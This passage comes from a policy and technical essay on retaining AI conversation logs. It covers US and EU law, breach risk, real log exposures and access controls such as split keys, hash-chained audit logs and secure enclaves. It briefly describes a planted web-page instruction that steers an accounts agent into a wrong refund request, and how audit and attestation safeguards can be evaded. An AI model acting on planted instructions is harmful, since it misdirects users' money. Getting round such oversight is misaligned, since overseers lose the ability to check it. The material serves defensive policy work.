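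A chat that someone in Ohio deleted in June 2025 may therefore still be in OpenAI's legal archive, while one deleted by someone in Paris probably is not. Lightcap wrote that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the archive. The order set no date for deleting the archive.

### Twenty million conversations, and then 88 million

OpenAI later had to hand over conversations from a different pool. They were a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. OpenAI had proposed a sample of 20 million, with identifying details removed, but then wanted to search it and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. The publishers wanted the whole sample, and Wang agreed with them in November 2025.

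OpenAI objected that a whole conversation exposes more than a single question and answer, which was all that a similar order against Anthropic had covered. OpenAI is right about privacy, because identifying details are often spread over several messages. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) records that a later order gave the same 20 million logs to the authors suing in the related class action.

Stein upheld the production order on 5 January 2026. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that he relied on three safeguards: the number of conversations had been cut from tens of billions to 20 million, identifying details would be removed, and a protective order limited who could use the logs. He also distinguished the chats from secretly recorded telephone calls, because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

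Sampling, the first safeguard, protects users as a whole better than it protects anyone in the sample. If OpenAI held at least 20 billion conversations, a given one had at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, but a person whose conversation was selected had all of it disclosed. The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* dismisses the other two safeguards as nonsense. The research above largely supports its view of de-identification, but it goes too far on the protective order. A lawyer who tried to identify users could face sanctions, whereas AOL's data had no such protection once it was on the open internet.

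In addition to the 20 million logs in the sample, Wang ordered OpenAI on 9 March 2026 to produce 88 million generated before the company introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these additional logs as anonymous and recently discovered. The parties were to discuss the privacy terms in a confidential conference.

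In July the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting chat logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denied violating a preservation order and opposed the request in August (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). That dispute appears to be unresolved. The main question, whether training on copyrighted work is lawful, was also still before Stein in November (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

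Once a company stores conversations, litigants can obtain those relevant to their lawsuits, even if the lawsuits have nothing to do with safety. Divorcing spouses, employers and business rivals would request records from a five-year archive of API traffic unless the statute that created the archive prohibited such requests.

### A duty to keep and a duty to search in US law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches and seizures by the government, but not by a private company acting on its own initiative. A logging law therefore raises two constitutional questions, first about what it requires the company to do and later about how officials obtain the logs.

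The main authority on whether the government can require companies to keep records of their customers' activity is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz*, the 1974 decision on bank records discussed earlier. The Supreme Court reasoned that a bank was already a party to its customers' transactions, and that requiring it to keep copies was not a search because the government received nothing at that stage. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that the government seizes customers' cheques when it forces a bank to copy them. Justice Lewis Powell joined the majority but warned that financial records reveal a person's activities and beliefs, and that at some point government intrusion would go too far.

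Unlike a duty to keep logs, a duty to read or scan every conversation for signs of crime may lead a court to treat the company as the government's agent. Each scan may then count as a government search without a warrant. For this reason, the court in *United States v. Rosenow*, the case on reporting child abuse material, put great weight on companies' freedom not to search. The court also rejected the defendant's argument that police had seized his data by asking providers to preserve it, since he could still use his accounts. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argues that copying someone's messages at the government's request is a seizure and usually needs justification when the copy is made. If the Supreme Court took his view, a mandate to keep everyone's conversations would be at serious risk of being struck down.

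The second question, access, depends on the third-party doctrine. Under this rule, people generally lose their constitutional expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Taken literally, the doctrine would let officials obtain chat logs without a warrant.

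Two later cases, however, required warrants for data held by companies. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), investigators had asked an internet provider to preserve a businessman's future emails, then obtained about 27,000 of them without a warrant. A federal appeals court held that this violated the Fourth Amendment, but allowed the evidence because the investigators had relied on a statute in good faith. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for location records that telephone companies had collected over 127 days. The Court reasoned that phone users had not meaningfully chosen to share their movements and that the records revealed too much about their lives.

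De Mello Barreto draws three factors from *Carpenter* and applies them to AI. Conversations are deeply revealing, which favours protection, and their reach is approaching that of mobile phones. The third factor, whether collection is inescapable and automatic, is the weakest for users, because people choose to type their questions. That may change as models become part of operating systems and standard office software. That objection is arguably already weaker for API traffic, since an employee whose firm has installed an agent may have no choice about using it, and a supplier whose details pass through the agent doesn't know that they do.

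Courts have begun to rule on AI conversations, but mostly on other legal questions. In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), Judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not cover a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case. One reason was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure to the authorities, so the defendant could not have expected confidentiality. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT materials of a woman representing herself, under a separate rule for work done to prepare for a lawsuit. Stein's emphasis on voluntary disclosure came in a civil dispute over evidence.

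None of these decisions settles whether police need a warrant for model logs or whether Congress could make companies keep them. Under current law, a mandate that required companies only to store the logs and officials to get a warrant for access would have a good chance of being upheld. It would be much easier to challenge in court if it also required scanning or let officials obtain the logs with an ordinary subpoena.

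### European limits on general retention

European law requires that keeping the data itself be justified, an issue that *Shultz* largely leaves unaddressed. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may process only the personal data necessary for its purpose (data minimisation) and may keep it in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). Data about health, sexual life, religion and political opinions gets additional protection.

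Under the GDPR, a company can refuse to delete a person's data if a law requires the company to keep it. That law must be EU or member-state law, and it must be proportionate. An American logging statute would not meet the first condition, so a provider might have to keep a French user's chats under American law and delete them under the GDPR. The 2025 preservation order created this conflict. When asked whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI said only that it had to follow the law and was challenging the demand.

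The Court of Justice of the European Union has spent more than a decade deciding when a data retention law is proportionate, mostly in cases about telephone and internet records.

| Ruling | What companies had to keep | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) | Everyone's traffic and location data, for 6 months to 2 years | The court struck down the EU directive |
| *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016) | Similar data under Swedish and British law | General retention to fight crime unlawful; targeted retention for serious crime allowed |
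| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | Similar data under French and Belgian law | General retention allowed only for a limited time during a serious threat to national security; looser rules for IP addresses |
| *SpaceNet* (2022) | Traffic data for 10 weeks and location data for 4, under German law | Unlawful despite the short periods |
| *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) | Air passenger records for 5 years | Six months allowed for everyone; longer only for passengers with an objective link to a risk |
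| *La Quadrature du Net* (2024) | IP addresses, used to find copyright infringers | Allowed for ordinary offences if companies store the data so that it can't reveal people's private lives |

In the 2014 case, the court objected that the directive covered people with not even a remote connection to serious crime. It also found that the directive set no objective limits on access and did not link the length of storage to the usefulness of the data. The court did not require measurements to accept the chilling argument that keeping such data without telling people was likely to make them feel under constant surveillance.

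### How far these rulings reach model logs

Most of the telecom rulings rest on a directive about electronic communications services, which carry messages between people. A model provider takes part in the conversation rather than relaying it to someone else, so the directive probably doesn't apply to an ordinary exchange with a model. A government defending a mandate could also argue that the logs are meant for investigating dangerous products, which is closer to keeping factory records than to tracking telephone calls.

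Falling outside that directive helps a logging law less than it might seem. In the 2020 *La Quadrature du Net* ruling, the court also considered companies the directive doesn't cover, including hosting services, and held that the GDPR rules out general and indiscriminate retention by them too. The air passenger case didn't involve telecoms at all. Both rulings rest on the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which would also apply to a logging law.

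The difference in content makes a mandate harder to defend. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the court found that the directive did not destroy the essence of the right to privacy, partly because it did not give access to what people had said. In *Schrems* (2015), on data transfers to the United States, the court held that general access by public authorities to the content of communications compromises that essence. A mandate that kept content with the provider and allowed access case by case would avoid the general access at issue in *Schrems*. But it would still require far more intrusive storage than any of the laws in the table, most of which the court rejected.

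In *SpaceNet*, the court rejected a law that required ten weeks' retention of traffic data on nearly everyone, so even a 30-day legal duty to keep the content of all API traffic would face a similar objection. The result might be different if the duty applied only to a few of the most dangerous models, because the court has allowed retention that targets particular people or places on objective grounds. But a category of models is not quite either, and the court has not had to decide whether targeting one would be enough. A provider that chooses to keep the data for 30 days relies instead on its own interest in security and has to justify the retention under the GDPR.

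A requirement to keep everyone's content for five years would very probably fail in court. The court asks whether retention is strictly necessary, so a government would have to show that keeping more than about a month of traffic improves detection, and that evidence is missing. An order to preserve specified records after an incident or a suspect comes to light is more likely to be upheld, and the court has expressly accepted such orders for serious crime. A requirement to keep only metadata and delete it soon would also be easier to defend than one covering content, though governments lost most of the telecom cases, which concerned metadata.

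### What a statute could protect that company policy does not

People are not necessarily better protected without a mandate. Companies decide how long to keep conversations and can change that decision, as Anthropic did for its strongest models in June 2026. Zero data retention is available only to approved business customers. When OpenAI previewed its private monitoring system, Axios reported that it was likewise limited to eligible enterprise and API customers and excluded consumer subscribers.

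Companies also have considerable freedom over what they disclose. As de Mello Barreto explains, the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts access to users' communications, with exceptions for consent, protecting the provider's own property and emergencies. Firms usually claim consent through privacy policies that few people read, and lawyers often question whether that is enough. Under the emergency exception, a company may send a conversation to the police when it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. Each firm makes that judgement itself, so a nervous one may disclose too much.

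A narrow mandate could replace some of this discretion with rules. It could cover only models above a danger threshold, require deletion on a fixed day, and forbid the use of stored logs for advertising or training. De Mello Barreto also suggests independent boards to review monitoring patterns for signs that use is expanding. The same proposal includes a right to sue, which would help because suing under a privacy policy is often hard.

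Congress could also keep the logs out of ordinary lawsuits. It has already made the copies of census returns that businesses and other respondents keep immune from legal process. A similar clause would have stopped the publishers from demanding records that existed only because of a safety mandate. But such records might also prove that a company had injured someone, so the clause would need an exception for victims.

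The strongest reply is that legislatures can loosen limits on access more easily than they can persuade companies to build an archive from nothing. Australia's 2015 telephone data law gave about 20 named agencies access. Industry evidence to a later parliamentary inquiry listed more than 80 other bodies, including local councils, that had sought the data under different laws. The 2015 law had restricted one route to the records but left the others open. An AI statute would need to override every other power to demand the logs, or its list of permitted readers would do little to limit who could read them.

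A maximum retention period protects privacy more firmly than a list of permitted uses, because nobody can repurpose a deleted record. The limit also has to cover copies that a company keeps under its own terms of service. Otherwise, the law would require companies to store people's data without limiting how long they can keep it.

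## How longer retention enlarges a data breach

Deleting logs limits the damage from a breach, because an intruder can copy only what the provider still has. If daily traffic is steady, the number of stored records is proportional to how long the provider keeps them. A provider that logs a million requests a day holds 30 million under a 30-day rule and about 1.83 billion under a five-year rule. An intruder who copies the whole archive therefore gets about 61 times as many records under the five-year rule.

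### The arithmetic of exposure

Suppose that each year an archive has a 2 per cent chance of a breach that exposes everything in it. This rate is an assumption for illustration and does not describe any real company. The chance that a breach exposes a given record before the provider deletes it is then:

- 30 days: 1 − 0.98^(30/365) ≈ 0.17 per cent
- Five years: 1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6 per cent

In this model, the longer retention rule raises the average loss from 600,000 requests a year to about 37 million, though the chance of a breach in any year stays the same. A mandate would also create several archives. If ten providers each faced the same risk independently, the chance of at least one breach within five years would be about 64 per cent.

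The model leaves out how long an intruder stays. Someone who copies new traffic every day for six months gets about seven months of records from a 30-day log and five and a half years from a five-year log, so the longer log exposes less than 10 times as much traffic, rather than 61 times. The model also assumes steady traffic. If traffic doubles every year, most of a five-year archive is recent, and the archive is only about 17.5 times the size of a 30-day one.

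Other omissions make long retention look safer than it is. A larger archive is worth more effort to an attacker, and more staff and software may need access to it, so the 2 per cent chance of a breach would probably rise with the retention period. The model also counts every record as equally harmful. A stolen password is useless once its owner changes it, but a diagnosis from four years ago can still embarrass someone.

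### Exposed logs at AI companies

In January 2025 the cloud-security firm Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, that anyone on the internet could read. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat history and API keys in plain text. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz told the company. Wiz did not establish how long the database had been open and reported no theft. The oldest entries dated from 6 January, less than a month before Wiz found them, so a 30-day retention limit would not have removed any.

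Companies that resell access to other developers' models, or build apps on them, have made similar mistakes. Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) covers Vyro AI, which makes image and chatbot apps. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* covers Chat & Ask AI, an app that runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* covers 302.ai, a reseller, and TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* gives the dates.

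| Company | What it had stored | How long outsiders could reach it | What outsiders are known to have taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vyro AI, 2025 | 2 to 7 days of logs from three apps, with prompts and login tokens | Months; specialised search engines had listed the database since mid-February | No reported theft |
| Chat & Ask AI, January 2026 | Complete chat histories: 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, by the finder's count | Unknown | The finder's own sample of a million messages |
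| 302.ai, 2026 | 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs | About a month after discovery in early August; unknown before that | No evidence of malicious access |

The figures for Chat & Ask AI are uncertain. An automated summary in the OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026) gives 406 million records from more than 18 million users, and a record may not be the same as a message.

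Because Vyro AI kept logs only briefly, someone who found its database once would have got a week of them at most, but someone who returned every few days from February could have collected months of logs.

A strict retention limit on model developers would not have prevented any of these leaks, because the exposed copies belonged to companies between the developers and the users. Chat & Ask AI could keep a user's complete history long after OpenAI or Anthropic had deleted its own copy of the same requests.

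### A confirmed theft of chat transcripts

In October 2026, criminals twice broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that they took billing information, datasets and secrets (credentials that let people or programs into a system). The affected customers included Notion, which makes workplace software with a built-in AI assistant.

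According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the stolen data included transcripts of conversations with the assistant. Notion had used Fireworks to classify them for a feature that shows customers how their staff use AI. The theft affected less than 1 per cent of Notion's workspaces. For the vast majority of those, the transcripts were not labelled with the writer or workspace and contained no tool results. They still contained everything users had typed, including their names if they had given them.

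Fireworks should not have had the transcripts, because its contract with Notion ruled out retention. But Notion admits on its help page, quoted in KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026), that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Fireworks maintains that the breach did not affect its model-running service, which keeps nothing by default. Both statements could be true if copies of the traffic had ended up on the development machines that the intruders reached on 24 October. Neither company has explained how Fireworks came to have the transcripts.

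Fireworks noticed that second intrusion on the day it happened, according to Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026). If the transcripts were taken then, even same-day detection came too late to prevent it. Identifying whose data was taken took much longer. Fireworks first alerted Notion on 2 November about a dataset that turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion deleted all its data at Fireworks on 4 November, learned on 6 November that customer data might be involved, and contacted affected customers on 9 November.

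Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies document how sensitive data moves within and between systems, and how long it stays there. With such a record, Notion might have found the forgotten copies before the thieves did. A retention law would need to cover copies held by contractors. Otherwise, a provider could meet its deletion deadline while a contractor still held the same text.

### Salt Typhoon and systems built for investigators

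The telephone network is the closest precedent for an attack on systems that companies must maintain for investigators. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires American carriers to be able to intercept a customer's calls when a court orders it. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the American government links to China, broke into at least nine American telecom companies, by the White House's count in December 2024. Officials estimated that the campaign had lasted one to two years. A later advisory from security agencies in several countries dated the wider activity back to at least 2021.

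In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also confirmed that the hackers had copied some of the information that was subject to law-enforcement requests under court orders. The agencies did not say how long the hackers had been able to see that information.

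The intruders took far more metadata than content, probably in part because telephone companies keep call records but don't normally record the calls. A spy therefore has to listen to a conversation as it happens. A mandate to log AI content would remove that protection, because an intruder could read years of conversations from before the break-in.

The copied court-order material suggests another danger. A provider under a logging mandate would have files of misuse alerts and police requests, and an espionage group that reached them could learn whether anyone had noticed its accounts. These files are far smaller than the logs of ordinary traffic but need stronger protection. The precedent is limited, because the agencies did not blame the interception law for the intrusions, and China would have had reasons to attack American telephone companies even without that law.

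### What attackers look for in API traffic

Credentials are the easiest part of a log to turn into money. Developers paste passwords and API keys into prompts, and agents forward configuration files that contain them. After the Fireworks breach, Notion searched the affected messages for keys to its own API and revoked the ones it found, Infobae reports. Thieves also search for credentials. In a 2025 attack on companies that used Drift, an AI chat agent, they exported the text of customer-support cases and looked through it for API keys and passwords, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

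Criminals use stolen model credentials to resell access at the victim's expense, a practice security companies call LLMjacking. Greig reports that Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million in total at some organisations. Attackers who find such credentials in a stolen log can therefore use them to pay for further attacks and hide who is behind them.

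Source code in the logs would also attract attackers. A programming agent may send large parts of a company's software to the provider with each task, so a five-year log could contain the current version and a history of how the engineers built it.

Some of the most dangerous material in a log quickly loses its value to an attacker. When a company uses a model to look for flaws in its own product, the response may describe some that nobody has fixed yet. Suppose engineers find flaws at a steady rate and fix each one after 60 days. A 30-day log would contain half of the unfixed flaws, and a five-year log would contain all of them. For this kind of material, good security in the first month matters more than the retention period.

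Hazardous outputs don't lose their value in the same way. If a model's safeguards fail and it gives useful help with a biological weapon, the log preserves the answer. A log of flagged traffic exposes fewer people than a full log, but it concentrates this material. Anthropic's ordinary terms allow it to keep flagged exchanges for up to two years, so a thief might prefer that small store to the much larger 30-day log.

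Metadata is less valuable, but criminals can still use it. After a November 2025 breach at the analytics company Mixpanel, OpenAI warned API customers to expect convincing phishing messages, because the exposed data included names, email addresses and user IDs. A thief who also knew which models a customer used, and when, could make those messages more convincing.

### Encryption and separate storage

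Encryption at rest means that a company stores files in scrambled form and its systems unscramble them for authorised programs. It protects the files from someone who steals a disk or a backup tape without the key. It offers much less protection against an intruder who has taken over an account that can read the log. A database that accepts queries from anyone, as DeepSeek's did, returns readable text even if its disks are encrypted.

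Misuse detection makes encrypted logs harder to protect, because the monitoring software needs regular access to the content and therefore to the keys. A provider that scans only the latest 30 days could move the keys for older records to a system with no network connection. An intruder in the live system could then read only a month of text, even if the provider had kept five years of it. Opening the older records would take longer, which is acceptable for most investigations, and the provider could require several people to approve it.

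Separate storage limits how many records one break-in can expose. Suppose a provider splits its archive equally among 100 customers' own cloud accounts, each with the same 2 per cent yearly risk. The expected loss is still 2 per cent of all records a year. But the chance of losing everything at once becomes negligible, while the chance that at least one account leaks each year rises to about 87 per cent. A bank might guard its logs better than the AI company would, but a small shop probably wouldn't, and customers with weak security would raise the expected loss.

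A provider can also store conversations separately from account names. A thief who takes only the conversations then has to identify people from the text, as with most of the Notion transcripts. This slows the thief down, but earlier research on re-identification suggests the delay may be short.

### Redaction and destroying the keys

Redaction on entry removes secrets before the log is stored. Software looks for text with a recognisable form, such as an API key with a standard prefix or a card number of the right length, and replaces it with a marker. It will miss a password described in an ordinary sentence. It also leaves source code and descriptions of flaws untouched, because these have no fixed pattern.

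Even an accurate filter misses many secrets in a large archive. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 1,000 contains a secret and the filter catches 95 per cent of these secrets. The 30-day log from the earlier example would still contain 1,500 secrets and the five-year log about 91,000, though many of the older ones would no longer work.

Redaction can also destroy evidence. In the Hugging Face case, stolen credentials among the agents' files helped to connect the two companies' investigations. Providers could partly solve this problem by replacing each secret with a keyed hash, a fingerprint that nobody can compute without a separate key. An investigator who has a leaked credential could then ask the provider whether it appears in the log, but a thief with only the log would learn nothing useful about the credential.

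Deleting logs by destroying their encryption keys makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. The provider encrypts each day's log under a separate key and destroys that key when the retention period ends. A thief who took the encrypted files earlier but never got the key cannot read them either.

Destroying an encryption key doesn't erase copies of the logs that left the encrypted system in readable form, such as a search index, an analyst's spreadsheet or a file sent to a contractor. It also fails if a backup of the key survives, and it can't protect text that a thief has already read. The keys become a target too, because an intruder who destroys one can erase a day of evidence.

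Preservation orders affect how the provider should divide its encryption keys. If a court orders the provider to preserve one customer's records from March, and the provider uses a single key for each day, the provider has to keep everyone's traffic from those days readable. With a separate key for each customer and day, it can keep that customer's March keys and destroy the rest on schedule. For 10,000 customers, the provider would hold 300,000 keys at a time under a 30-day rule and about 18 million under a five-year rule.

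## Controlling who can read the logs

Encryption and deletion limit what a thief can take from the logs, but they do little to restrict people who have permission to read them, such as a reviewer who looks up a former partner's conversations or a police force that asks for more than it needs. A provider can limit these readers' access with a fixed procedure for requests and technical controls that make the procedure hard to skip.

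### One request from start to finish

Suppose a web page with planted instructions led the accounts assistant to ask the wrong supplier for a refund. An investigator at a public authority wants to see what the model received. In a well-controlled system, the request would go through seven steps:

1. The investigator cites a legal basis, such as a section of the logging statute or a court order.
2. The request names its scope: the software firm's account, three days in March, and only the tool calls and fetched web pages.
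3. Someone independent of the investigator compares the scope with the stated reason, and can narrow it or refuse.
4. The key system releases the keys for that account and those days. With a separate key for each customer and day, this opens 3 of the 300,000 keys in the earlier example.
5. Before any text appears on the screen, the system writes an entry in an access log with the reader, the approval, the records and the time.
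6. The provider notifies the software firm. If this would warn a suspect, a judge can postpone the notice to a fixed date.
7. The investigator deletes all working copies when the case closes, and the access log records the deletion.

Notifying the people affected is the step most likely to fail. The provider can notify the software firm, but usually not the clerk or the supplier named in the payment records. A statute would have to require deployers to pass the notice on, and even then many people mentioned in a conversation would never learn that someone had read it.

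The procedure also works badly for questions that involve more than one account. After finding the planted sentence, the investigator will want to know which other customers' agents received it, and a request limited to one account won't reveal that. The provider could run the search automatically across all accounts and return only a list of matches. The investigator would then need a new approval to read any of the matching conversations.

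Emergencies need an exception, because a reviewer should not have to wait a day for approval during an attack. The reviewer could open the records at once, provided that the system immediately alerts the approver, who must rule on the access within a day.

### Four readers with different needs

| Reader | What the reader needs | Narrowest useful access | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's safety staff | Enough text to tell misuse from a false alarm | Flagged exchanges and the messages around them | Standing rules, with outside checks afterwards |
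| Incident investigator | The full sequence of events, including what no filter flagged | Everything from named accounts or runs over a fixed period | An official outside the investigation |
| Police with a warrant | Evidence about a particular suspect | The records the warrant describes | A judge |
| Outside researchers | Patterns across many users | Totals and descriptions of groups | A privacy or ethics board |

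Safety staff open records too often for anyone to approve each case in advance. An outside auditor could check a random sample of the access log instead. Suppose reviewers open 10,000 conversations a year and the auditor examines 500 of those cases. If 50 of the 10,000 were improper, and the auditor can recognise an improper one, the chance of finding at least one is about 92 per cent. If only one was improper, such as a reviewer looking up a former partner, the chance is 5 per cent. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting repeated abuse than a single abuse, which is more likely to be discovered if the customer is notified.

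Incident investigators need the widest access. In the Hugging Face case, the transcripts that OpenAI first selected contained only about 30 per cent of the activity related to the attack. Limiting investigators' access by date and account is therefore safer for the inquiry than limiting it by subject matter.

How much police can see under a warrant depends on who searches the logs. If the provider's staff extract the records the warrant describes, officers see only those records. If officers have their own login, whether they stay within the warrant depends on their restraint and on someone checking the access log.

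Researchers can often work without reading the raw logs. For a study of how much time programmers save with Claude, Anthropic gave the testing organisation METR only totals and group descriptions, which were enough to estimate average time savings. For the Hugging Face investigation, however, two METR staff read raw transcripts at OpenAI. A summary of those transcripts could easily have omitted the falsified tool calls.

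### Splitting a key between several holders

A rule requiring two people to approve a decryption is weak if one administrator can copy the key. Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides a key into shares so that a set number of them can be combined to rebuild it, while any smaller number reveals nothing about the key.

A small example shows how this works. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11, so that 15 becomes 4. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The system picks a random number, here 4, and uses the line f(x) = 7 + 4x. Each holder receives one point on the line:

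- The provider's share is f(1) = 11, which becomes 0.
- The regulator's share is f(2) = 15, which becomes 4.
- The independent auditor's share is f(3) = 19, which becomes 8.

The system then erases the line. The key is the value of the line at x = 0, which none of the holders has.

Suppose the provider and the auditor agree to open the records. Their points are (1, 0) and (3, 8). Between them, x rises by 2 and f(x) rises by 8, so the slope is 4. Stepping back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 0 − 4 = −4, and adding 11 gives the key, 7.

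From its own share, the provider knows only that the line passes through (1, 0). If the key were 3, a slope of 8 would fit, because 3 + 8 = 11, which becomes 0. If the key were 10, a slope of 1 would fit. Each of the 11 possible keys has exactly one slope that fits, so the provider's share doesn't make any of them more likely. Real systems use the same method with far too many possible keys for anyone to try them all.

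If opening the archive requires two of the three shares, no holder can open it alone, and it stays readable if one share is lost. But any two holders can open it without the third, so in this example the regulator and the auditor could read the records over the provider's objection. Some legislators would consider this the purpose of the scheme, but it would give many customers a reason to leave. Requiring all three shares would give the provider a veto, but losing any one share would then make the archive permanently unreadable.

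Splitting keys also complicates deletion, because at least two of the three holders have to destroy their shares to make a day's log unreadable, and each has to trust that the others did. Whoever combines the shares to rebuild a key could also keep a copy. Using a separate key for each customer and day limits the damage from a copied key, and some systems let the holders decrypt a record jointly without assembling the key.

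Splitting the decryption key cannot control what the provider did with the text before encrypting the log. The provider handled the text in readable form to run the model, and an extra copy in a debugging file can be read without the key. Split keys also work better for older records than for recent ones, because misuse-detection software has to read recent records regularly.

### Access logs that reveal tampering

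The access log is useless if the people whose access it records can edit it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes chaining the entries with hashes. The system computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash, so changing one entry changes every hash that follows.

A toy version of the calculation multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds the new entry, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. The starting value is 1. Suppose a reviewer opens 12 records on Monday, 500 on Tuesday and 40 on Wednesday, and later changes the 500 to a 5.

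| Day | Records opened | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Tuesday | 500, changed to 5 | 40 | 50 |
| Wednesday | 40 | 59 | 89 |

An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 50 for Tuesday, finds 40 in the log, and knows that something changed there. The toy rule is easy to cheat. Changing 500 to 399 would leave every fingerprint the same, because the two numbers differ by 101. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute. Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source program that uses SHA-256 and reports the position of the first mismatch.

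A chain alone doesn't stop someone who controls the whole log from altering it undetected. That person could replace 40 and 59 with 50 and 89, and the altered log would pass the check. Deleting Wednesday's entry would also leave a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues describe replaying the chain as a way to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but this works only if an outsider holds a recent fingerprint. An auditor who received the number 59 on Wednesday evening could detect both changes. Ojewale and colleagues do recommend extra protection of this kind, including digital signatures and outside timestamping services.

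Even with an outside copy, the chain can't prove that every event was recorded. If an administrator reads conversations from a backup file without using the review tool, the system writes no entry, and the existing entries still form an intact chain. As Ojewale and colleagues put it, the check shows that the timeline is complete only relative to the stored log.

Comparing a log with records that someone else keeps can reveal some omissions. A separately managed key system can count the keys it releases, and that count should match the number of entries in the access log. An auditor could check the content log by comparing the tokens it records with the tokens on customers' bills, because a provider has a strong reason to bill for everything. Neither check would catch someone who already had a readable copy of the logs.

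The provider can store only the fingerprint of each conversation in the chain and keep the text elsewhere. It can then delete the text on schedule without breaking the chain.

### Running searches inside secure hardware

Some questions don't require anyone to read the conversations. The search for the planted sentence, for example, only needs to return a list of the accounts that received it. The difficulty is assuring customers that the search program does only that.

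Secure hardware is one answer. Some server processors can set aside a region of memory and encrypt it, so that the machine's administrator and its operating system can't read what is inside. The process has four stages:

1. The processor loads the search program into the protected region and computes its hash.
2. The processor signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation.
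3. Whoever holds the key to the logs checks the signature, and compares the hash with that of the program that auditors approved.
4. If they match, the key holder sends the key directly into the protected region. The program decrypts the logs there, runs the search and releases only the result.

If a provider secretly changed the program to copy out full conversations, the program's hash would change, and the key holder would refuse to send the key.

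Approval of the program therefore matters as much as the hardware. Even an approved program can reveal a lot through its answers. If one query finds that 12 people in a firm asked about insolvency, and the same query without the finance director finds 11, the reader learns that the finance director asked about it. The program has to reject queries about small groups and limit how many similar queries one reader can make.

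Customers also have to trust the chip, and the provider's own staff may be the main threat to it. In 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected regions on recent Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it is open to the company running the data centre but not to a remote intruder. Ansari lists subverting attestation among the ways a company running a model might cheat, and judges none of the twenty governance mechanisms in his survey adequate against a company with the resources of a state. Secure hardware is probably worth having against outside hackers and curious employees, but it can protect against a determined provider only if outsiders inspect the machines.

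### Clio and analysis by summary

A tool can also let people study usage by showing them descriptions of large groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*, a model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any description that still contains private information. An analyst might see "debugging web applications" and the share of conversations in that group, but never the conversations.

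To test accuracy, the company generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known subjects. Clio assigned 94 per cent to the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. People also checked the summaries of 200 real conversations and found 96 per cent accurate, with most mistakes in long conversations that covered several subjects. In the privacy test, the final descriptions of 5,000 real conversations contained no private information. But those conversations produce far fewer than 5,000 descriptions, so a rare leak had few chances to appear. The method costs an estimated $49 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices.

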